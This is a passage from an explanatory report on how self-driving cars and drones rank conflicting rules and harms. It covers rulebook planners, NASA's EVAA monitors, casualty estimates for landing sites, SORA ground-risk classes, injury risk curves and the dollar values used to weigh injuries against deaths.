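2. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest group, which means that the car may break those rules but pays a penalty that grows with the violation.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest group alone, then the lowest two together, then the third-lowest alone, and so on. It tries every combination of lower groups before it touches a higher one.
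4. It stops at the first combination that works and reports which rules the car had to break.

The software enforces each rule through a *control barrier function*, a formula that turns a condition on the car's position or speed into a limit on its steering and acceleration at each moment. Relaxing a rule loosens this limit. With N groups, the software may have to try up to 2ᴺ combinations, or 4,096 for a rulebook with a dozen groups.

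Xiao and colleagues compare finished trajectories by the most important rule each one breaks, and prefer the trajectory whose rule ranks lower. If the two rules rank equally, the trajectory with the lower violation score is better. When a trajectory breaks several rules of that rank, only the highest of their scores counts. Using only the highest score departs from the 2019 guarantee. For example, the method treats scores of 0.4 and 0.1 on two equally ranked rules as tied with scores of 0.4 and 0.3, although the first pair is clearly better.

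Stopping at the first workable combination can also miss the best trajectory. Suppose a car can pass a parked van by crossing the line by a metre at normal speed, or by half a metre at half that speed, because the required clearance is smaller at lower speeds. If normal speed meets the minimum speed limit and half speed does not, the software relaxes only the lane-keeping rule, finds the faster pass and stops searching. The slower pass is better by the team's comparison because its lane-keeping score is lower, even though it takes twice as long.

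### Three simulated streets

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three streets, each with a moving car in the next lane. They also used it to judge hand-drawn trajectories, and a trajectory failed if the software could find a better one.

| Street | Least-violating trajectory found | Hand-drawn trajectory | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parked car, one pedestrian | Minimum speed 0.539 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Same as the trajectory found |
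| Two parked cars, two pedestrians | Minimum speed 0.646 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| One parked car, two pedestrians, one just out of the car | Stops behind the parked car | Lane keeping 0.025, moving-vehicle clearance 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

On all three streets, the car could not obey every rule, and the software gave up the minimum-speed rule first. All three hand-drawn trajectories failed. The test is very strict, since even a slight improvement over a trajectory is enough to fail it. The team suggests adding a "provisional pass" for near misses.

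On the third street, the ranking favours stopping behind the parked car and staying there, because lane keeping ranks above minimum speed. The team judged this undesirable and relaxed lane keeping by hand, which let the car pass with scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. They also chose by hand which groups to relax for the alternatives on the second and third streets. A longer version of the work, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), acknowledges that the ranking may not produce reasonable driving on any of the three streets. It suggests inserting a rule about reaching the destination partway up the rulebook, above lane keeping, to reverse the preference for stopping.

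The longer version also tests a controller that sees only 20 metres around the car and updates its plan as it drives. The team moved the parked cars on the first two streets slightly aside, because otherwise this controller would also have stopped behind them. On the third street they relaxed the lane-keeping rule again. The car broke the minimum-speed rule by more than it did with full knowledge of the scene, scoring 0.622 instead of 0.441 on the first street, 0.722 instead of 0.528 on the second, and 0.603 instead of 0.359 on the third. Each step took about 0.9 seconds on a desktop computer. At 30 mph a car travels 12 metres in that time, so it would hit or miss the child running out between parked cars before the controller finished computing. Xiao and colleagues expect better solvers to cut the time considerably.

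### Planning in real time and under uncertainty

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, made planning faster by giving up strict priority between rules. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, they solve one optimisation per planning cycle instead of the several difficult ones needed to solve the hierarchy level by level. They sort the rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), square each violation and multiply it by a weight for its tier. The largest weight is 10⁸ times the smallest.

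This is a weighted sum built to behave like a priority order most of the time. A large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a breach of safety, and squaring the violations makes the penalty for small breaches very low. With weights of 10⁸ for safety and 1 for efficiency, a safety violation of 0.0001 adds the same penalty as an efficiency violation of 1. In return, the planner typically needs 28 milliseconds per cycle, and it never took more than 104 milliseconds once the team capped the solver's time. It also records which rules it relaxed. It relaxed its collision-distance rule on about 2.5% of steps and its route-following rule on about 17%.

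The team ran the planner in simulation on 150 traffic scenes from a public Waymo dataset and compared it with the recorded human drivers. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than the humans'. The gap was larger for some rules, at 2.9 points for keeping off surfaces not meant for driving, 2.3 for speed limits and 2.1 for staying on the drivable area, mostly because of the hardest scenes. The planner has no specific term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. The scenes rarely tested some of these 12, so high scores on them are weak evidence that the planner follows them.

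The 2019 definition compares definite outcomes, whereas a real planner has only probabilities. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule its own measure of risk and its own threshold. The measure can be the average violation, the worst case, or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Only the excess above the threshold counts:

excess risk = max(0, risk − threshold).

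The planner then compares excess risks in strict priority order. All risks below the threshold count as tied, so lower-priority rules can decide between the options. This also addresses a problem in Bremner and colleagues' robot governor, where exact ties between distances were too rare for the lower laws to matter.

Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated motorway merge. The rules, in order of priority, were avoiding collisions, not forcing the car behind to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and maintaining comfort. The initial trajectory already met the collision threshold, so the planner moved on to the braking rule after about 0.01 milliseconds. It reached its final choice within 22 milliseconds, under its limit of 50. These times exclude about 370 risk evaluations, each of which simulated how the surrounding drivers might react. In practice, a neural network would usually estimate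 these risks, and its errors would carry over into the ranking of trajectories.

Among options with a collision risk below the threshold, the planner ignores differences in that risk and will choose a smoother ride even if a crash is somewhat more likely.

Planning further ahead can avoid some violations. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as the car approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead obeys every rule until the car is alongside the truck and can no longer avoid a violation. The proposed planner accounts for the sign as soon as the sensors detect it and moves the car back into the right-hand lane early. It uses a rule hierarchy only for the conflicts that remain.

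*ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars with rulebooks attached, lets the order of the rules vary with the situation. For example, an ambulance on call may put progress above keeping to its side of the road. The *ScenicRules* software can also swap the priorities of whole groups of rules to match people's stated preferences between trajectories.

The evidence of commercial use dates from 2019, when Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's cars worked this way. They added that their account did not necessarily represent current or future products. Torc develops self-driving trucks, but Hajieghrary and colleagues state that its 2026 work describes research, not any production system. Neither statement shows whether a vehicle now in service uses a rulebook.

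## Civil drones: which hazard takes control, and where to crash-land

Aviation had rules for emergencies long before aircraft could fly themselves. Under American federal regulations, a pilot may break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. Pilots must normally fly high enough that, if an engine fails, they can land without undue hazard to people or property below. Small drones must give way to all other aircraft. These rules put people first, but they leave the pilot to decide what to do in an emergency. Early proposals for drone ethics tried to have software make that decision. The designers of one, Ethan, started from the Rules of the Air, and NASA started from a safety device for fighter jets.

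That device, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, monitors the terrain around an F-16. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system locks out the pilot at the last possible moment, flies an escape manoeuvre and then returns control. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots. Mark Skoog, who led autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, extended the idea to aircraft with nobody on board through the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, or EVAA.

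### A monitor for each hazard

EVAA uses *run-time assurance*, a design in which simple, checkable monitors take control from a complex system when it is about to cross a safety boundary. The complex system flies the mission and may include machine learning. Regulators don't have to certify everything it might do if they can trust the monitors and the switch that gives the monitors control.

Skoog explains in Aviation Week's 2021 podcast interview *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* that one monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the system it guards. EVAA therefore has separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, obstacles, airspace limits and other hazards. Hook and Skoog add in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are easier to test than one complex one.

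The drawback is that two monitors can call for opposite manoeuvres. EVAA settles the conflict as follows:

1. Each monitor works out the consequence if it does not get control.
2. It takes the weight of that consequence from a shared set of "rules of behavior".
3. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.
4. That monitor commands its avoidance manoeuvre, and control returns to the mission software once the danger has passed.

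Skoog stresses that the Moral Compass architecture does not set the weights, so a regulator can supply them, and they can change during a flight. In the interview, Aviation Week's Graham Warwick imagines a drone that loads Tulsa's noise and privacy rules as it flies into the city from open country. The rules in NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* rank human safety above property and property above the mission. In some circumstances, they allow a drone to wreck itself to avoid a piloted aircraft.

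### When the ground and another aircraft conflict

Suppose a cargo drone is flying up a valley, with a hillside on its right, when a light aircraft comes round a bend towards it. In this illustration, loss of life has a weight of 100, loss of the drone 10 and a late delivery 1. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* likewise labels an air collision "loss of life" and a ground collision "loss of property". The aircraft monitor reports 100, the ground monitor 10 and the route-following software 1, so the aircraft monitor gets control. If the drone can miss the light aircraft only by turning into the hillside, it crashes and the people in the aircraft live.

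Skoog compares the decision to that of a driver who can avoid a cat only by going off a cliff, and who should pick the option with the least consequence. When there are only two options, and each avoids one hazard by causing the other, responding to the gravest threat also gives the least harmful result. A third option can break this link:

| Manoeuvre | Light aircraft | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Misses by 300 metres | Hits |
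| Climb to the left | Misses by 150 metres | Clears |
| Continue | Hits | Clears |

A monitor that checks only for other aircraft and selects the maneuver that passes farthest from them would turn the drone right. The turn would destroy the drone unnecessarily, since the climb avoids both hazards.

The ground monitor waits until the last moment to act so that it does not interrupt flights needlessly. If the aircraft monitor keeps control for even two seconds past that moment, the ground monitor may take over too late to keep the drone from hitting the ground.

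The weights also depend on where the drone is flying. A ground collision endangers only property if nobody is on board or below. If there are hikers on the hillside, turning right would replace one danger to life with another, so the ground monitor should report 100 as well.

EVAA's design appears to include a remedy. Skoog's diagram of the second phase contains the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that monitors report which manoeuvres would create a new hazard and how serious it would be, though the diagram gives no procedure. The ground monitor can supply this information. NASA describes a simulator flight in the Sierra Nevada in which the monitor's display showed that turning left would clear the mountains but turning right or flying straight on would not.

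With such reports, the software could score each manoeuvre by its worst consequence and choose the lowest score. In the valley, continuing scores 100, turning right 10 and climbing left 0, so the drone climbs. This avoids the needless crash because the software ranks manoeuvres, whereas the basic Moral Compass ranks hazards. If the hillside blocked the climb too, both turns would score 10 and the drone would deliberately crash. Ethan's ordering also starts by comparing worst violations.

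### What NASA tested

NASA began flying EVAA on a small drone in May 2017. Skoog reports a flight test in which route following, airspace limits and ground avoidance competed for control near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. The test showed control passing between conflicting functions. None of the three dealt with other aircraft, so the test did not cover the conflict in the valley.

The second phase, called Resilient Autonomy, was a joint project with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Defense Department. It added monitors for other aircraft and a forced-landing system. The team planned to fly them on the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and cruises on wings, but the pandemic moved most of the testing to simulators. NASA reports that the simulated system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration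 for small drones. It also reports that forced landings were at least as safe as those of a human pilot flying within sight of the aircraft, but only for rural and wilderness areas, which have far more empty places to land than towns do. NASA's article doesn't give the rates behind either result.

*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's own report, concludes that EVAA could resolve priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards. There is less evidence from actual flights. NASA's *Research, Technology, and Engineering Report 2021* (2022) records only basic functional flights of the modified HQ-90 and flights of the ground-avoidance function on a Cozy, a small piloted aircraft, in late 2021.

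The project ended that year. The FAA had funded further flights on a small piloted aircraft and planned to use EVAA as a reference when writing certification guidance. The Defense Department was planning its own HQ-90 flights, and NASA's technology transfer office took over the software. The work also contributed to F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance that ASTM International published in October 2017.

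### Expected casualties at a landing site

When the aircraft's own systems degrade, a second switch in EVAA can bring in emergency functions such as forced landing. The drone then needs a place to come down. Unlike the yes-or-no labels in Ethan's low-fuel case, a calculation of expected casualties includes how many people are at a site and how likely the drone is to hit them. Armed forces make related estimates before a strike. For deaths, the calculation has five steps:

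1. Take the probability *p* that the drone comes down in a given place.
2. Multiply by the area it strikes, *A*, in square metres. This covers the drone's width and any distance it slides.
3. Multiply by the number of people per square metre, *ρ*. The product *Aρ* is the average number of people in the area struck.
4. Multiply by the share of those people without shelter, *s*.
5. Multiply by the chance that an unsheltered person dies if struck, *d*, which rises with the energy of the impact.

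The result is

expected deaths = *p* × *A* × *ρ* × *s* × *d*.

Suppose a delivery drone's battery is failing over a park where a few people are walking. The drone can land there at once, under control, or head for an empty yard a kilometre away. The route to the yard crosses a busy shopping street, and there is a 5% chance that the drone will lose power above it. With illustrative numbers, the two choices compare as follows:

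| Factor | Land in the park | Head for the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of coming down among people | 1 | 0.05 |
| Area struck | 2 m² | 8 m² |
| People per m² | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Share without shelter | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of death if struck | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |

Landing in the park would cause one-eighth as many expected deaths as trying to reach the yard, even though the yard is empty. A controlled landing is slow and strikes a small area, whereas a drone that loses power falls fast. A method that labelled only the landing sites would choose the yard. The yard is better only if the chance of losing power over the street is below about 0.6%, so the decision depends heavily on how well the drone can estimate its remaining battery life.

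### NASA's in-flight risk assessment

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built software that makes part of this calculation on board an eight-rotor drone. Ancel, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, explain that it predicts where the drone would fall if it lost control. It then estimates the probability of at least one casualty there, counting serious injuries as well as deaths. A table combines this figure with the chance of losing control:

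| Chance of losing control | Casualty probability below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10% to 50% | Continue | Go to assigned landing site | Land now |
| 1% to 10% | Continue | Go to assigned landing site | Go to assigned landing site |
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Refer to operator or continue |

Shelter greatly affected the estimated casualty probability on a test flight in March 2022. At one point, the software used a density of 5 people per 100 m² and calculated a probability of 0.31. Further along, the density was 10 people per 100 m², but the probability fell to 0 because the predicted impact point was a building and the software treated everyone inside as fully protected.

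The table uses bands rather than the product of the two probabilities, so the drone can continue when expected harm is higher and divert when it is lower. If the chance of losing control is 0.9% and the casualty probability is 0.7, the product is 0.0063 and the drone continues. If the chance of losing control is 1% and the casualty probability is 0.25, the product is 0.0025, but the drone diverts.

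The table also works badly for dense crowds. When the chance of losing control is between 10% and 50%, the drone flies away from a moderate crowd but lands immediately if the casualty probability reaches 0.75. This rule can bring the drone down where there are the most people, although a controlled landing is gentler than a fall and the predicted impact point may be some distance from the ground directly below.

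*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes test flights of software that chooses how a drone responds to hazards. In the first 61 flights the software only logged its decisions, and in the next 54 it could command the autopilot. The flights took place between August 2021 and October 2023 over a range with no buildings or bystanders, so the team added virtual ones. When hazards triggered different responses, the software gave first priority to landing immediately, then to going to an assigned site, then to hovering. On one flight, the drone was between two virtual buildings, which triggered a hover, and over a dense virtual crowd, which triggered an immediate landing. The drone therefore began to descend, and the pilot took over within seconds.

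At one point on the March 2022 flight, the software recommended landing where there were 30 people per 100 m², partly because it estimated that less than two minutes of battery life remained. Flying sideways to clear ground first could have been much safer. If a controlled landing strikes an area of 2 m², it would hit 0.6 people on average. Suppose the drone instead flies 50 metres to clear ground, with a 5% chance of losing power over the crowd, and strikes 8 m² if it falls. It would then hit 0.12 people on average (0.05 × 8 m² × 0.3 people per m²). A fall would hit people harder, but even if it killed everyone it struck, flying to clear ground would cause fewer deaths on average unless a controlled landing killed less than a fifth of the people it hit.

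The test autopilot could not make that move. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that it could only land, hover or return to an assigned site. They add that the virtual surroundings allowed good verification but not full validation.

Another weakness is that the software estimates the chance of *at least one* casualty. If people are spread randomly, a crash with three expected casualties has about a 95% chance of causing at least one, and a crash with six has about a 99.8% chance. Both fall in the table's highest band, although the second crash has twice as many expected casualties.

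### Ground risk before take-off

Regulators use similar factors before a flight to decide how reliable a drone must be. In the European Union, many operators that need approval use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Its current version, 2.5, is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The agency's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do.

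SORA has ten steps. The operator describes the flight, finds its ground risk class, and lowers the class if measures such as a parachute would reduce the danger. The operator then assesses the risk of hitting manned aircraft. The two results set an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must give on matters such as design, maintenance and training.

The initial ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* gives these values for smaller drones:

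| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Below 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Below 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Above 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Not covered |

A drone two metres across, flying at 30 metres per second over a town with 3,000 people per km², is in class 6. If it would not break through the roof of an ordinary house and does not fly over large open-air gatherings, the class drops to 5, which has the same effect as cutting the population to a tenth. A flight whose final class is above 7 falls outside SORA and needs the stricter certification process.

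Under the expected-casualty formula, expected deaths rise in proportion to population density. At 3,000 people per km² (0.003 per m²), the falling drone from the park example would kill 8 × 0.003 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0048 people on average. To meet the target, it could lose control no more than about once in 4,800 flight hours, or once in 48,000 over a district ten times as dense. SORA's own model is deliberately cautious about the area struck, as EASA bases it on the crash of a fixed-wing drone, which sweeps a larger area than other types.

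SORA counts only deaths among people who are not involved in the flight. Serious injuries, which NASA's software counts as casualties, do not count towards the target. Damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate assessment, and privacy and environmental protection are outside the method's scope. Mid-air collisions have their own limit of one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion hours where air traffic control separates aircraft. Because the limits are separate, an operator cannot offset extra danger on the ground with extra safety in the air.

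These limits apply to a whole operation and do not rank landing sites during an emergency. The drone over the park could have full approval and still need a rule for choosing between risk to the people below and risk to the street it would cross to reach the yard.

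## Which harms are counted and how a crash gets a severity score

The calculation for the drone over the park counted only deaths. A walker's broken arm, harm to a dog, a smashed windscreen and the loss of the drone would have added nothing to either total. Every method of ranking options depends on a list of harms and gives zero weight to any harm not on it.

A single system can also rank the same harm differently in different situations. Ethan's four general principles give the aircraft priority over other property, but in its low-fuel case, damage to the aircraft ranks lowest, below damage to objects on the ground. Operators have an interest in protecting their own vehicles, which bystanders might well rank lower.

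Broken traffic rules are harder to classify as harms. Crossing a solid line, for example, hurts nobody by itself. A designer can count only the collisions it might cause, or give it a separate penalty because other drivers rely on the line. A weighted sum that includes both the predicted chance of a collision and the penalty may count the same danger twice.

### A cat and a duck

In late October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a liquor-store cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). The company promised a donation to an animal rights organisation. Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution asking the state legislature to let voters decide on driverless cars. The companies need state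 permits but no approval from a city or county (KQED, 2025). A news report in the AI Incident Database cites a July 2025 survey in which 67% of San Francisco voters supported Waymo, up from 44% in September 2023.

The following March, a car that Avride was testing in Austin, Texas, with a person in the driver's seat, killed a duck nesting near a park lake. A resident wrote that the car had just run a stop sign and did not slow down. Avride denied that the car ran the stop sign, citing the car's data (Landymore, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, 2026). The company called the event a "wildlife collision" and paused testing on roads around the lake (Axios, *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, 2026).

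Neither company has described a choice between harms. If Waymo's account is right, its car may never have detected the cat. Onlookers cannot tell whether a car missed a duck or detected it but gave it no weight, because the car behaves the same way in both cases.

Still, people counted these deaths as harms, and so does the incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor's entry *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) classifies the deaths of the cat and a dog as an "AI Incident" because they are harms to living beings, though the monitor's labels appear to be automated.

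It is less clear how much weight an animal should have. If the software treats a cat as property, an ordinary cat probably counts for less than a scratched bumper, and few of the people who mourned KitKat would accept that. Public anger is also a poor guide, because it may depend on how well known the animal was, which a car cannot detect. KitKat and the duck both had admirers, but a stray killed on the same street might have gone unnoticed. Where the law puts human life above animals and property, as German law does, the animal's weight matters only when the options are equally safe for people.

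### From impact speed to injury

Crash researchers grade people's injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that doctors cannot currently treat. A shallow cut is level 1 and an open fracture of the upper arm is level 3. The grade reflects tissue damage, treatment, lasting impairment and quality of life, among other things. A person's maximum AIS (MAIS) is the grade of their worst injury, so someone with three serious injuries scores the same as someone with one. "MAIS3+" means the worst injury is level 3 (serious) or higher.

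A planner cannot know the injury in advance, but it can predict the speed of the impact. An *injury risk function* turns that speed into the chance of an injury of at least a given grade. Researchers usually fit it to crash records by logistic regression, which gives an S-shaped curve:

p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bv))

Here v is the impact speed, b sets how steeply the risk rises, and the risk reaches 50% when v = a/b. *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, by Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, who all worked at Waymo, adapts a set of German curves to the ages of American pedestrians. With v in km/h, its values are a = 1.824 and b = 0.060 for a moderate injury or worse, a = 4.257 and b = 0.073 for a serious injury or worse, and a = 7.000 and b = 0.087 for death.

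Suppose a car brakes from 30 mph but is still doing 20 mph, or 32 km/h, when it hits a pedestrian. For a serious injury, the exponent is 4.257 − 0.073 × 32 = 1.921. Since e^1.921 is about 6.83, the risk is 1/7.83, or 12.8%. The same steps give the rest of this table:

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death | Car's kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 km/h (30 mph) | 74% | 32% | 5.6% | 100% |
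| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 52% | 13% | 1.5% | 44% |
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 30% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 11% |

Campolettano and colleagues applied the curves to 42 pedestrian collisions recorded by dashboard cameras over about 66 million miles of driving in Los Angeles. The risk of a serious injury ranged from under 2% to about 55%. The front of the vehicle hit most of the pedestrians. Contact with the side transfers less of the vehicle's motion, so the team divided the speed by 1.5 in those cases, treating a side impact at 15 mph as a frontal impact at 10 mph.

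The curves are least reliable at low speeds, where driverless cars often hit things. A logistic curve never reaches zero risk, and this one gives a 14% chance of a moderate injury even at a speed of zero. A planner using it unchanged would assign a risk of injury to a car stopped next to a person.

The severity score depends as much on the crash data as on the formula. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted new curves for the IIHS to 202 American crashes. Their curve for serious injury puts the risk at about 50% at 48 km/h, compared with 32% in the table. They attribute the gap between American and German results largely to taller American vehicles. At 35 mph, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury is 52% when hit by a car of median height and 90% when hit by a pickup of median height. At 15 mph the risks are nearly the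 same, at 9% for the car and 11% for the pickup.

Neither set of curves was fitted to data on children like the girl in Santa Monica. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone aged 15 or under, because a bonnet that strikes an adult's hip may strike a child's chest or head. The curves that Campolettano and colleagues adapted start at age 15.

A more accurate severity function gives a planner more reasons to treat people differently, including by age. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, a pedestrian of average age (42) hit at 32 km/h has a 19% chance of a serious injury, and an otherwise similar pedestrian of 72 has a 36% chance. A planner that used age to choose between them would steer towards the younger one.

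### Kinetic energy as a shortcut

Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by kinetic energy, which needs no crash data and tracks the risk of some injuries fairly well. At 32 km/h, a car has 44% of the kinetic energy it has at 48 km/h, and the risk of a serious injury is 40% as high. But the risk of death is only 26% as high, while the risk of a moderate injury is still 71% as high.

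Transferred energy is a poor measure for comparing harm to different people. If a car hits a pedestrian and carries them along at its own speed v, it transfers ½mv² of energy, where m is the pedestrian's mass. At the same speed, a 30-kg child receives a third as much energy as a 90-kg adult, so a planner that minimised transferred energy would hit the child rather than the adult. Yet Schubert, Babisch and colleagues found in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* that children were at higher risk of injury than young adults.

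For crashes between vehicles, researchers generally prefer to measure severity by *delta-v*, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. If a one-tonne car and a two-tonne car meet head-on at a combined speed of 60 km/h and lock together, the light car's speed changes by 40 km/h and the heavy car's by 20. The total energy lost is one figure for the whole crash, so it can't show that the people in the light car are worse off.

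Delta-v curves also have faults. NHTSA warns that the crash sample behind its curves overrepresents severe crashes and lacks injury grades for people in cars over ten years old. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, a 2025 paper that uses these curves, adds that above 85 km/h the curve for the chance of any injury fits poorly with those for more serious injuries. Statisticians often fit a separate curve for each injury grade, so two curves can cross, which would imply that a serious injury is more likely than an injury of any kind.

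### The functions Waymo has published

Waymo has published more of these functions than any other robotaxi operator. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) explains why it wanted new ones: existing models mostly relate injury to speed alone and leave out the person's age, sex and size relative to the vehicle. Its main functions, written with outside researchers, cover three groups:

- For people inside cars, McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, in *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, use American crashes from 2001 to 2019. One function covers impacts from every direction, where earlier work usually had a separate model for each.
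- For pedestrians, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues use 3,112 German collisions with passenger vehicles from 1999 to 2021. Their predictors include speed, age, sex, height relative to the bumper and whether the vehicle was braking. They also have separate curves for lorries and buses, whose undersides caused 20% of pedestrians' worst injuries, compared with 6% for passenger vehicles.
- For motorcyclists, Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, in *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, use 2,499 German collisions up to 2023, the most recent data of the three. They combine the speeds of both vehicles into an "Effective Collision Speed", which was the only significant predictor of the gravest injuries.

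Waymo uses such functions to grade its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company simulates emergencies that other road users start. If the simulated car crashes, an injury function gives the probability of a MAIS3+ injury for each person involved. Waymo then compares the result with that of a simulated attentive driver in the same emergency.

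None of these papers shows that the car uses an injury function while driving. If it did, perception errors would directly affect the score, since a wrong estimate of the other vehicle's position can turn a predicted rear impact into a side impact. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) proposes a simpler function for use on the road. Its severity model gives the highest weight to one vehicle striking another's side, then to frontal impacts and then to rear impacts. A designer sets these weights by hand.

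### A common scale in dollars

An injury function gives separate probabilities for a broken wrist and a death. To rank two options with different mixes of injuries, a planner that uses a weighted sum needs a figure for how many broken wrists are as bad as one death. Governments already use such figures to decide whether a crash barrier or a safety rule is worth its cost.

The American figure is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which the U.S. Department of Transportation uses to measure the benefit of preventing a death. It is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current value, for a base year of 2025, in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical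 Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026).

Each grade of injury counts as a fraction of that value. The fractions below come from FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), by the federal regulator of lorries and buses:

| Worst injury | Fraction of VSL | Value | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
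| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |
| 6, untreatable | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

On this scale, 334 minor injuries are worse than one death, and a minor injury that is sure to happen is as bad as a 0.3% chance of death. The second comparison is closer to what a car might face. If hard braking is sure to bruise a passenger, braking scores better only when it lowers someone else's chance of dying by more than 0.3 percentage points, or prevents other harm of equal value.

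The fractions turn the injury curves into a single severity score. At 32 km/h, Campolettano and colleagues' curves give a 1.5% chance of death, an 11.3% chance of surviving a serious or worse injury, and a 39.6% chance of a moderate one. Counting all the survivors of serious injuries at level 3, and everyone else as having a minor injury, the score is

0.0145 × 1 + 0.113 × 0.105 + 0.396 × 0.047 + 0.476 × 0.003 ≈ 0.046 deaths,

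or about $660,000. At 48 km/h the score is 0.104 deaths, or $1.48 million. Slowing from 48 to 32 km/h therefore cuts the score to 45%, almost exactly as much as it cuts the energy. The match breaks down at 16 km/h, where the score is 21% of its value at 48 km/h and the energy is 11%. Part of that gap comes from the curves' habit of predicting injuries even at a standstill.

Property goes on the scale at its repair cost, which leads to awkward results. Wrecking an empty $50,000 car counts as worse than giving someone a minor injury, valued at $42,600, at least before adding the medical bills and lost work that FMCSA counts separately. A strict priority order with people on top would never allow a car to injure someone to save property. Animals can be included only if someone assigns them a dollar value. Suppose braking hard for a duck creates a 2% chance that the car behind hits the braking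 car and its driver suffers a minor injury. The expected harm is 0.02 × $42,600, or $852, so on this scale the car should brake hard only if the duck's life is valued at more than that.

### Whether such trades are legitimate

Many people find these sums repugnant. In a well-known 1998 example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable. By the same reasoning, preventing bruises doesn't justify a death, however many people would be bruised, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as the person who dies.

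A more technical objection to the official figure is that the VSL measures what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million, so the figure is of little use for valuing large risks. A car in an emergency may impose a large risk on a bystander who has not agreed to it.

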